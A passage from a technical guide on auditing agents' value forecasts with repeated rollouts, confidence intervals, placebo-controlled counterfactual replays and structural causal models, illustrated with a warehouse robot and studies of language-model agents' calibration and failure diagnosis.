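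It may be impossible to repeat a run exactly from the restored state, in which case the auditor can test only claims about probabilities. The auditor needs to run several continuations without changing anything to see how much the model's behaviour varies by itself. Otherwise, a difference that appears after a change could be the same variation. *Belief-State Engine* recommends using a fixed model version where the provider offers one and running both sides of a comparison on the same day. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove the variation either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), success rates on 500 programming tasks varied across ten identical evaluations, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation.

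## Running rollouts and deciding how many are enough

Once an auditor can return the warehouse robot to the junction, they can estimate its real chance of arriving in time by running it from there many times and counting how often it does. The estimate won't be exact, but the auditor can calculate in advance how far off it is likely to be.

### The estimate and its standard error

The Monte Carlo estimate of a true value is the average return over K independent rollouts:

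V̂ = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) / K

The standard error of the average return over K rollouts, the typical distance between that average and the true value, is σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many rollouts. In the first forklift example, the return was 6.2 in half of all runs and 4.58 in the other half, so σ is 0.81. The robot's estimate of 6 was too high by 0.61. With sixteen rollouts, the standard error is 0.20, a third of the robot's error, so large mistakes take few rollouts to find.

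When the outcome is success or failure, each G is 1 or 0 and the average is the success rate, p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K), which is largest when p is 0.5. An approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors. If the auditor repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true chance of success.

| Rollouts | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% interval |
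|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.167 | ± 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.112 | ± 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.050 | ± 0.10 |
| 256 | 0.031 | ± 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.025 | ± 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | ± 0.01 |

Suppose the auditor has established that the robot expects a 0.8 chance of arriving in time after a left turn and a 0.6 chance after a right turn. The auditor then runs 400 rollouts after each turn and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

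| | Robot's expectation | Arrivals in time | Success rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.8 | 284 of 400 | 0.71 | 0.023 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| Right turn | 0.6 | 256 of 400 | 0.64 | 0.024 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| Gap | 0.2 | | 0.07 | 0.033 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The interval for the left turn excludes 0.8, so the robot is overconfident about that aisle. Its expectation for the right turn is compatible with the results. The standard error of the gap is √(0.023² + 0.024²), or 0.033, so the expected gap of 0.2 is almost four standard errors above the measured gap. Left still seems to be the better choice, although the interval for the gap barely excludes zero. An auditor who checked only whether the robot chose the better aisle would have missed its overconfidence.

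### Stopping rules and rare events

The simplest plan is to fix the number of rollouts in advance. This can waste rollouts, because a state where the agent nearly always succeeds needs fewer than a state where it succeeds about half the time. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, varied the number when measuring how likely a language model was to solve a maths problem from various points in its solution. They started with 128 rollouts from each point and added 64 at a time, up to 256, stopping early if the 95% interval extended no more than 0.04 to either side. They used the Wilson interval, which still works for rates near 0 or 1, where the simple formula can give a standard error of zero.

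This rule saves few rollouts. By the Wilson formula, the first 128 rollouts are enough only if the measured success rate is below about 5% or above about 95%. Between about 12% and 88%, even 256 rollouts don't reach the target. The rule can also introduce a small bias. If the true rate is 8% but the first 128 rollouts happen to give 4%, sampling stops and no later rollouts can correct the estimate.

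Checking claims about rare events takes far more runs. If a robot has no collisions in n independent runs, the highest collision rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n (the rule of three). Two hundred clean runs therefore support only the claim that the robot collides in at most 1.5% of runs. Supporting a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or three weeks of continuous operation if each run lasts a minute. If one of the runs has a collision, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 runs in total.

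### What a second rollout from the same state adds

Ordinary records contain one outcome for each forecast, because the agent passes through each situation only once. If V is the forecast, v is the true value and G is the outcome, the expected squared error is

E[(V − G)²] = Var(G) + (V − v)²

where E means the average over repetitions and Var(G) is the variance of the outcome. The first term is noise that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's true error. If the forecast is 0.7 and the true chance of success is 0.5, the result is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. A perfect forecast would still score 0.25. An auditor who sees only the 0.29 can't separate the two parts, because the size of the noise depends on the true value.

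A restore lets the auditor run the agent from the same state twice. With two independent outcomes, the noise drops out:

E[(V − G₁)(V − G₂)] = (V − v)²

In the example, the product is 0.09 if both runs succeed, 0.49 if both fail and −0.21 if only one succeeds. These cases have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the average is 0.04, which is the true squared error alone. A single product means little and can be negative, so the auditor has to average the products over many states. The result estimates the average true squared error across those states.

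This average can reveal errors that a calibration check can miss. For example, the robot expects 0.8 at two equally common junctions where its real chances are 1.0 and 0.6. With one outcome per visit, its average squared error is 0.16. It would also be 0.16 if the real chance were 0.8 at both junctions, so single outcomes can't show whether the robot is wrong at both or right at both. With two rollouts per visit, the average product is 0.04 if the real chances are 1.0 and 0.6, and 0 if they are both 0.8.

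One rollout in each of many states is therefore enough to check calibration, but not to check a claim about one state. An auditor who can run 10,000 rollouts might start two from each of 5,000 junctions to measure the robot's average error, or 400 from each of 25 junctions to measure its chances at each one.

The method assumes a complete restore, and each rollout needs its own random numbers. If both rollouts use the same random numbers, G₁ and G₂ are always equal and the average goes back to 0.29. Hidden information can also raise the average. In the example where a forklift is out of sight in one of every six runs, the robot's best possible forecast is 0.8, but its real chance is 0.3 with the forklift and 0.9 without it. If both rollouts leave the forklift as it was, the average product is 5/6 × 0.01 + 1/6 × 0.25 = 0.05, even though the robot has made no mistake. Placing the forklift at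 random before each rollout, as described earlier, avoids this.

### Checking a value network against 256 rollouts

A language model solving a maths problem in text is unusually easy to return to an earlier point, because its state is only the problem and the solution so far, which can be fed back to the model. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used this in *VinePPO* to examine the value networks that train alongside language models in PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the true value at any point is the probability that the model solves the problem from there.

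For their most detailed analysis, Kazemnejad and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters and a set of competition problems. They divided solutions into reasoning steps, ran 256 rollouts from each step and treated the average result as the ground truth. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. The value network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% over training. Their replacement for the network, which averages a few new rollouts from each step (nine by default), was correct in 70% to 90% of cases.

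The reference, an average of 256 rollouts, is itself uncertain. When the true value is 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.031 and differs from the true value by more than 0.05 about one time in nine, so even a perfect predictor would fail the test that often. When the true value is 0.1, a perfect predictor would fail less than 1% of the time. Noise in the reference therefore can't explain why the value network failed in at least 35% of cases.

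By the same arithmetic, an average of nine rollouts would pass the test only about one time in five when the true value is 0.5. The score of 70% to 90% must therefore come mainly from steps where the model was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. It isn't evidence that nine rollouts are enough at a junction where the robot's chances are uncertain.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the network could rank options. They sampled five possible next steps from the same starting point and checked whether the network gave the highest value to the step with the highest ground-truth value. For most of training, its accuracy was little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Averages of new rollouts usually identified the best step, so the steps had detectable differences in value.

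Yet the network seemed well trained by a standard measure, explained variance, which ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total variation in the true values. An invented example shows how both results can be true. From one junction, a robot has a 0.9 chance of reaching a nearby dock after a left turn and 0.6 after a right turn. For a distant dock, the chances are 0.4 and 0.1. A network that has learned which dock is harder to reach, but nothing about the turns, could output 0.75 for the nearby dock and 0.25 for the distant one whichever way the robot turns. Its explained variance would still be 0.74.

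### Why value networks miss changes within an attempt

Later experiments with other models showed much the same pattern. Li and colleagues ran their rollouts at 19 points in each of 64 solutions. The measured chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the value network's predictions stayed almost flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

They trace part of the problem to training. With a reward only at the end, every point in a solution has the same target, R, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For a solution with T points, predictions v₁ to v_T and an average prediction of v̄, the training error splits into two parts:

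(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within one solution. If a model solves a problem and the network predicted 0.2 and then 0.8, the average squared error is 0.34. If it had predicted 0.5 both times, the error would be only 0.25. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction at each point would still be the true value, so the penalty doesn't make flat predictions inevitable. But training on only a few widely spaced points per solution reduced the error in how predictions varied within a solution by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.

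Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Hista and Numca* that a trained value network's estimates collapse towards the model's average success rate on the whole problem. They also compared the network with small numbers of rollouts in five subject areas, using 20 rollouts per state as the reference. A single rollout was further from the reference than the network in all five areas, but the average of two was closer in all five. On problems with many numerical steps, the average error was 0.223 with one rollout, 0.159 with the network, 0.133 with two rollouts and 0.111 with three. Because the reference used only 20 rollouts, even a perfect predictor would have shown an average error of about 0.09 at a true value of 0.5, so the order of the methods is more informative than the size of the errors.

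A value network that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate does better. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Bringing Value Models Back* and repeated the ranking test with different numbers of options, using averages of rollouts as the reference.

| Options | Guessing | Standard value network | Network that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
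| 8 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to estimate a smaller model's chance of success from its partial solution, and told it the smaller model's size and average success rate. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, a typical error of about 0.36. Their trained network's was 0.051, a typical error of about 0.23. They attribute GPT-5's poor result to its limited knowledge of the model it was judging. An auditor therefore can't assume that a more capable model's estimate can replace running the agent.

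Rollouts take time even when restoring a state is trivial. In VinePPO, replacing the value network with nine rollouts per reasoning step lengthened the average training step from 80 to 380 seconds for the smaller model and from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger one. An audit can run more rollouts per state because it needs to examine far fewer states than training does.

### Biases that more rollouts do not remove

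The standard error covers only chance variation. If the rollouts measure the wrong quantity, adding more of them gives a more precise wrong answer.

One such bias comes from stopping runs too early. If no reward is larger than R_max in size and the auditor stops after L steps, the missing part of the return can be at most

γᴸ R_max / (1 − γ)

For the robot, with a discount factor of 0.9, a largest reward of 10 and a cut-off at 60 steps, the limit on the error is 0.18. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 547, and the auditor would need 917 steps to bring the limit below 0.1. The real error may be much smaller than the limit. The robot can collect its 10 points only once, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the error is never more than about 0.018.

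Filling in the missing part with the agent's own value estimate, as many training methods do, would make the reference depend on the estimate being tested.

For a claim with a time limit, each run only has to last until the limit. If runs stop earlier, the auditor has no good way to count the unfinished ones. Suppose the limit is 60 steps and, out of 100 runs, 50 arrive within 40 steps, 20 arrive between steps 41 and 60, and 30 are late. The true success rate is 70%. If the auditor stops every run at step 40, counting unfinished runs as failures gives 50%, and leaving them out gives 100%. Runs that crash raise the same problem, and *Blind Spots*, a study of language models described below, counts them as failures.

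The choice of states can also create an apparent bias. Suppose the robot's real chance is 0.7 at every junction, but its estimates are noisy, with half at 0.6 and half at 0.8. If the auditor tests only the junctions with high estimates, the robot will seem overconfident by 0.1, even though its estimates are correct on average. The auditor should choose states without looking at the estimates, or at least test low estimates as well as high ones.

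Agents can create the same bias during learning. If both turns have a true chance of 0.7 and each estimate is independently 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, the higher of the two estimates averages 0.75. Q-learning uses the highest estimate as its target, so this excess feeds into later estimates. In 2016, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared the action values of Atari agents with the returns the agents went on to receive, and found that the values were often much too high. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found the same bias in actor-critic agents in 2018, and reduced it by training two critics and using the lower estimate. An auditor who looked only for overestimation could miss a different fault, the flat predictions that researchers have since found in language models.

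Finally, the rollouts have to use the same policy as the forecast, including its exploration setting. If the forecast assumes no exploration but the auditor leaves on the 1% exploration from the earlier example, 45% of 60-step runs will contain at least one random action. If that lowers the chance of arriving by 0.1 in those runs, the measured rate will be too low by 0.045, about twice the standard error with 400 rollouts. Changing a language model's temperature also changes its policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their models at a temperature of 0.6 but measured final accuracy at 0.35, so the success rates at those two settings belong to different policies.

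### Stated chances of success compared with outcomes

Kaddour and colleagues compared agents' estimates of the chance of success with a single outcome for each of 100 programming tasks, which on average required changes to 107 lines of code across four files. Some agents reviewed finished code, as described earlier. Others, built on the same model, made their estimates before work began or after seeing 25%, 50% or 75% of the attempt, and could read files but not run or change the code.

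| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

With 100 tasks, the success rates have standard errors of 4 to 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain most of these gaps. The agents' estimates fell during the work by almost the same amount in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. The agents seem to have become more doubtful in general without learning which attempts were going wrong.

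Across all methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code did. For the GPT model, for example, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.58. But with so few successes, the 95% interval for the 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

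*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

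In the second experiment, models received nine job offers in a row, earning a dollar for each correct solution and losing one for each failure. The 512 sequences contained only tasks that all the models could solve or that none could, so that half of all offers were worth accepting. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded. After nine offers, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless learned to accept only about half the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

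This experiment also provides some evidence about fidelity. Barkan and colleagues found that the models almost always accepted offers if their stated chance was above a certain threshold and declined them if it was below. But the model wrote the number before the decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision fit the number. The researchers also chose the thresholds to fit the decisions as closely as possible, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it would on new data.

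In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 larger programming tasks and estimated their own chances of success after each of up to 70 tool calls. Again, all were overconfident on average. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimates fell, but a separate agent judged the attempt, and the tasks and most of the models were different. It isn't clear which difference matters, so an auditor shouldn't assume that confidence moves in a particular direction during a task.

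Overconfidence is a more consistent finding. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods tested, and recommends using stated confidence only for ranking unless it has been recalibrated. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents' predictions of their own scores on long, specialised tasks were too high on average. Results varied so much between identical runs that comparing two configurations reliably took about five runs of each. Five runs would be far too few to measure a probability, since the standard error at a probability of 0.5 is 0.22.

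One outcome per task can show that a group of forecasts is too high, but not which forecasts are wrong. The design in *Blind Spots* (2026) comes closer to identifying the wrong ones. Before attempting each task, a model sees only the instructions and estimates its chance of success five times. The researchers then compare the average estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same task.

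To estimate the uncertainty of the overall result, they resample whole tasks instead of individual attempts, because several attempts at one task aren't independent tests of the model's calibration. For the same reason, the warehouse robot's auditor needs to resample whole junctions. If the robot's real chances vary between junctions with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 20 randomly chosen junctions has a standard error of at least about 0.045 as an estimate for the whole warehouse, however many rollouts the auditor runs at each one.

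## Replaying an episode with one thing changed

Some claims about a single decision in a recorded episode compare what the agent did with something that didn't happen. An engineer might say that a warehouse robot turned left because it expected the right turn to go worse, or that it turned right because it had seen a forklift. An auditor can check such a claim with a counterfactual replay, which involves restoring the moment before the decision, changing one thing and letting the robot continue.

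To check the claim about the right turn, the auditor forces the robot to turn right and sees whether the outcome is worse. This tests whether the supposed expectation was accurate, but not whether the robot held it. Evidence for that has to come from the robot's action values or another of the sources described earlier. To check the claim about the forklift, the auditor removes the forklift from what the robot sees and checks whether the robot still turns right. This directly tests whether seeing the forklift made the difference.

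Explanation tools can make these two kinds of claim look alike. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that answers questions such as "Why didn't the agent choose action b?" by simulating what would have followed from b. In the paper's example, an agent controls the pumps of four connected water tanks. The simulation may correctly show that b would have let the water levels drift. But it doesn't show that the agent rejected b for that reason, because the agent's actor outputs pump voltages without having to compare possible futures.

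### The steps and the placebo

Suppose that in the recorded episode the robot turned left and was late. The auditor can test the right turn as follows.

1. Restore the warehouse and the robot's memory to the moment before the turn, and check the restoration.
2. Force a right turn, then let the same version of the robot choose every later action.
3. Restore the same moment, force the original left turn, and let the robot continue. This is the placebo replay.
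4. Repeat both kinds of replay with new random numbers each time.
5. Subtract the success rate of the placebo replays from that of the changed replays.

The placebo matters because a failed run may succeed on a second try even if nobody changes anything. Suppose the robot arrives in time in 12 of 20 replays with a right turn and in 9 of 20 placebo replays. Compared with the original failure, the right turn seems to have helped in 60% of replays. Compared with the placebo, the success rate is only 15 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 16, so these replays don't show that turning right helps.

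*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule for failed runs of language-model agents. It counts a step as responsible for the failure if any of several replacement steps leads to success, and it does not correct for recoveries that would have happened anyway. If an agent has a 20% chance of recovering whatever the replacement, five replacements will produce at least one success 67% of the time.

The choice of alternative also affects the result. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay the decisions of an agent that answers questions by searching documents. They choose each alternative using only what the agent had seen before its decision, because an alternative chosen with knowledge of the original action can make a bad decision look good. Similarly, the robot's left turn might look good compared with reversing but bad compared with a right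 turn, so the auditor should choose the alternative before looking at any results.

As with ordinary rollouts, more replays reduce only the noise. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift from imperfect replay.

### Finding the step that mattered

The auditor may not know which decision to change. *Causal Agent Replay* offers five kinds of change at any step: draw the agent's action again from the same policy, force a particular action, replace the result the agent received, edit the history it sees, or switch to a different model from that step on. Drawing the action again seems the most neutral way to search for the step that caused a failure, but it can mislead the auditor.

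Suppose the robot chooses at random between left and right on step 25, and always arrives late after turning left and in time after turning right. On step 10, it chooses between two equally good lanes. If the auditor redraws the action on step 10 and lets the robot continue, the robot also makes a new choice on step 25, so half the replays succeed and the harmless choice of lane seems to matter as much as the turn. The paper's solution is to pick the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the result. Redrawing on step 26 no longer changes the result, so the rule correctly picks step 25.

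The auditor reaches the same answer by running a placebo at every step, which means keeping the original action and letting the robot continue from there. If the auditor keeps the original lane at step 10, half the replays still succeed. That is the same share as when the lane is redrawn, so redrawing it has a gain of zero. If the auditor keeps the left turn at step 25, none succeed, compared with half when the turn is redrawn, so redrawing it has a gain of 50 points.

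Changing one step at a time still misleads if two steps cause a failure together. If the robot collides only because it both skipped a scan and entered a narrow aisle, undoing either one prevents the collision, so each seems fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a synthetic test with a known answer, two steps that caused a failure only in combination received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about 0.

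### Diagnoses scored by replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use placebo replays to score how well one model diagnoses another's failures. The failing agents, called workers, handle refunds, product recalls and stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model reads a complete run, is told that the run failed, and names one step and one replacement action. The researchers restore the state before that step, execute the replacement and let the same worker finish. They strip out or shorten free text so that the diagnosing model can't pass advice to the worker.

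The score for replacing the original action aₜ with a′ at step t is

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where each Y is 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The second average is the placebo. Canale and Soulis run five continuations for each, so k is 5.

They kept only failed runs that rarely succeeded when replayed. A worker had to fail at least two of three independent attempts at the task. The researchers then replayed its own action at its first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and excluded the run if more than 20% of the continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Continuations from the first irreversible step succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but when the researchers replayed the worker's own action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% succeeded. A run that seems unrecoverable from one step can therefore be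 recoverable from another, so a single check at the start can't replace a placebo, in which the original action is replayed at the chosen step.

The best of 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, had a gain of 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between models remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The subtraction changed the models' order. GPT-6 Luna's replacements led to success more often than Claude Opus 5.5's (48.7% against 45.5%), but its gain was smaller (37.1 points against 42.9) because Luna chose steps from which workers were more likely to recover anyway.

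In one failed run, a worker paid a customer's refunds and then sent an inadequate email. Three of the proposed repairs had very different results.

| Replacement | Successes after the change | Successes with the placebo | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

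The new refund spoiled a run that the worker would often have completed correctly by itself. But with five continuations on each side, the gain for a single repair can have a standard error of about 32 points. The averages over 62 failures are therefore much stronger evidence than any single row of this table.

Many other benchmarks compare a diagnosis with a label assigned by a person or a model. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, matches the label in 67% to 96% of cases. For failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. Such failures were uncommon. Only 66 of the 596 failed runs in their own collection contained a step that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped too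 early, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped.

The shortcut of always choosing the last step does badly under replay. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to use it, the model's gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

A gain shows that a change would have helped, but it doesn't show what the agent believed. Canale and Soulis give the example of a worker that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could repair the run, and both would count as correct diagnoses. Some of their tasks put information in images, and in 17 of the 33 failures on these tasks, the worker never opened an image. It may have believed the images were irrelevant or had no expectation about them, and a replay that makes it open one would succeed in either case. Similarly, if turning right produces a large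 gain for the warehouse robot, the robot may have expected the right turn to be worse, expected it to be better, or never considered it.

### Changing what the agent sees and changing the world

An auditor can learn more about the agent itself by changing an observation in the replay and looking at the agent's next action. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *Bridge Evidence* with an agent that searches Wikipedia. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, and the agent used her name in its next search. To measure how much such passages mattered, the researchers deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read and replayed the rest of the run.

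The researchers did this for 23,322 documents. In 35.7% of cases, deleting the document made the run worse on a combined measure of the answer, the next search and the number of searches, even though the document by itself didn't help a model answer the question. An auditor who only reads the log could dismiss such a document. The model could still vary between runs even though the researchers turned off random sampling. Placebo replays, with every document left in place, would show how much of the 35.7% is due to that variation.

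Deleting a passage from the agent's input changes what the agent sees but doesn't change Wikipedia itself. With a physical robot, the auditor has to decide whether to edit the camera image, move the forklift, or do both.

| Forklift in the camera image | Forklift in the aisle | What a comparison with the placebo measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, because this is the placebo |
| No | Yes | The effect of seeing the forklift |
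| Yes | No | The effect of the forklift itself, if the robot still thinks it is there |
| No | No | The effect of both together |

To test whether the robot turned right because it saw the forklift, the auditor should use the second row and look only at the turn. If the robot now turns left and hits the invisible forklift, the edit caused the collision. To find out how the episode would have gone without a forklift, the auditor should use the last row and remove the forklift before the robot first comes near the aisle. Pakhomov and Nijkamp draw the same distinction for language-model agents. Editing only the history isolates the effect of what the agent is shown, not the total effect of an event.

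An edit to the history can also change more than the auditor intends. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which researchers took false statements from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An auditor who replaces an observation should therefore keep its source and length the same, and run a control that changes an equally long but irrelevant passage.

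### What usually happens and what would have happened

Repeating the right turn with new random numbers shows the auditor what usually happens after a right turn from that moment. A manager might instead ask whether the robot would have arrived in the same episode, with the same forklifts crossing at the same times. Knowing exactly how often each turn succeeds may not be enough to answer that question.

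Suppose two hidden coins determine whether the robot arrives, one for a left turn and the other for a right turn. Heads means it arrives. The robot makes only one turn per episode, so nobody ever learns how both coins landed. In one warehouse the two coins always land the same way, and in another they always land opposite ways.

| | Coins always match | Coins always differ |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals after a left turn | 50% | 50% |
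| Arrivals after a right turn | 50% | 50% |
| The robot turned left and arrived: chance that a right turn would also have worked | 1 | 0 |

The records from the two warehouses would look identical, no matter how many episodes they covered or how often the auditor forced a right turn in other episodes. To get the answer, the auditor would have to return to the same moment with the same results for both coin flips, which is impossible in a world that cannot be reset.

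In a simulator, the auditor can rerun the episode with the same random numbers and make the robot turn right, but the answer may depend on how the simulator is programmed. One program might draw a number between 0 and 1 and let the robot arrive if it is below 0.5, whichever way the robot turns. Another might let the robot arrive after a left turn if the number is below 0.5, and after a right turn if it is above 0.5. The two programs have the same success rates but give opposite answers. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example with four outcomes, where swapping two ranges of the random number changes the answer but leaves every probability the same. A replay with the same random numbers is evidence about the real warehouse only if those numbers stand for things that the turn would not have affected, such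 as when a forklift driver set off.

### Common random numbers

Sharing random numbers between two replays is also useful for the question of what usually happens, because it can make the comparison more precise. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. Each pair of replays gets new numbers, but the left turn and the right turn within a pair use the same ones. Meng and colleagues do this with their search agent, and the average for each branch stays the same. Only the noise in the difference changes:

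Var(Y_L − Y_R) = Var(Y_L) + Var(Y_R) − 2 Cov(Y_L, Y_R)

Y_L and Y_R are the results of the left and right turns. If the same forklifts tend to delay the robot on both routes, the covariance is positive and the noise falls. In the earlier example, 400 rollouts per turn gave a 7-point gap in success rate with a standard error of 3.3 points. In the best case, where the left turn succeeds whenever the right turn does, 400 pairs with common random numbers would reduce that error to 1.3 points. Separate random numbers would need about 2,700 rollouts per turn for the same precision. If the routes behave like the coins that always differ, sharing random numbers doubles the variance.

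Each random number must serve the same purpose in both runs, even after the runs diverge. If forklifts and robot sensors draw from a single stream of random numbers, one extra sensor reading shifts every later draw for the forklifts. The auditor can avoid this by giving each source of chance its own stream and labelling the draws by time step. This is harder with language models, as *Causal Agent Replay* acknowledges. Once two conversations differ, the same random number may select a word in an unrelated sentence.

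### Inferring the randomness of an episode

Sometimes the auditor has a record of the episode and a model of the environment, but not the random numbers. A structural causal model can then fill the gap. It writes each new state as

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

where A is the action, U contains everything that chance decides and f is a fixed function. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, explain the idea with Alice, who accepted one of two job offers and regrets it. What she has since learned about the companies tells her something about the circumstances she could not see when she chose. She can hold those circumstances fixed and work out how the other job would have gone. For the robot, the auditor infers which values of U fit the recorded episode, replaces the left turn with a right turn, and runs the model forward with those values.

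Buesing and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, averaging these answers over recorded episodes gives the ordinary success rate of the other action. But this average can't confirm an individual answer. In the two-coin example, the right turn would have worked in exactly the episodes where the left turn did if the coins always match, and in exactly the other episodes if they always differ, so the average is 50% in both cases.

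To get a definite answer, the auditor has to assume something about how chance works. Oberst and Sontag propose a model based on Gumbel noise. For each possible outcome i with probability pᵢ, the model draws a number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1, converts it to gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

This selects each outcome with the right probability. To ask about another action, the auditor draws values of g that would have produced the recorded outcome, then swaps in the other action's probabilities. The outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to the recorded outcome's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability.

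Suppose the robot's real chances of arriving are 0.8 after a left turn and 0.6 after a right turn. Out of 100 episodes, the left turn would work in 80 and the right turn in 60, so both would work in at least 40 and at most 60. If the robot turned left and arrived, the chance that the right turn would also have worked is therefore between 40/80 and 60/80, or 0.5 and 0.75. The Gumbel model gives 0.75 because it assumes the largest possible overlap. For the two coins it gives 1, which amounts to assuming that they always match. Assuming the largest overlap is often a sensible guess, but Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can test it.

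Counterfactual replays may be more useful for finding suspicious episodes than for establishing what would have happened in them. Oberst and Sontag tested a treatment policy in a simulated hospital, using a model that ignored blood glucose. The model's estimates, including the counterfactual ones, wrongly favoured the policy. But they also examined a patient who had died and who, according to the model, would have lived under the policy. They found that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

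Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, applied the method to a language model that configures a simulated mobile network. They recorded the Gumbel noise used to sample the model's words, inferred the network's randomness from its measured performance, and asked what would have happened if the operator had given a different instruction. Over 100 tests, the average error in data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a new run that ignored the original episode. They measured error against a rerun of the network emulator with the same seed, so the test shows that the method can recover the emulator's result, which depends on how the emulator uses its random numbers.

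### When the two runs drift apart

After one change, the replay may soon have little in common with the recorded episode. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) took an agent's chosen action off its list of options and ran the agent again on live websites. At the next step, the agent chose the same page element as in the original run only 28.1% of the time, and the word overlap between the two pages scored 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The comparison doesn't include a rerun without the change, so some of the difference may come from the websites or from the model's own variation.

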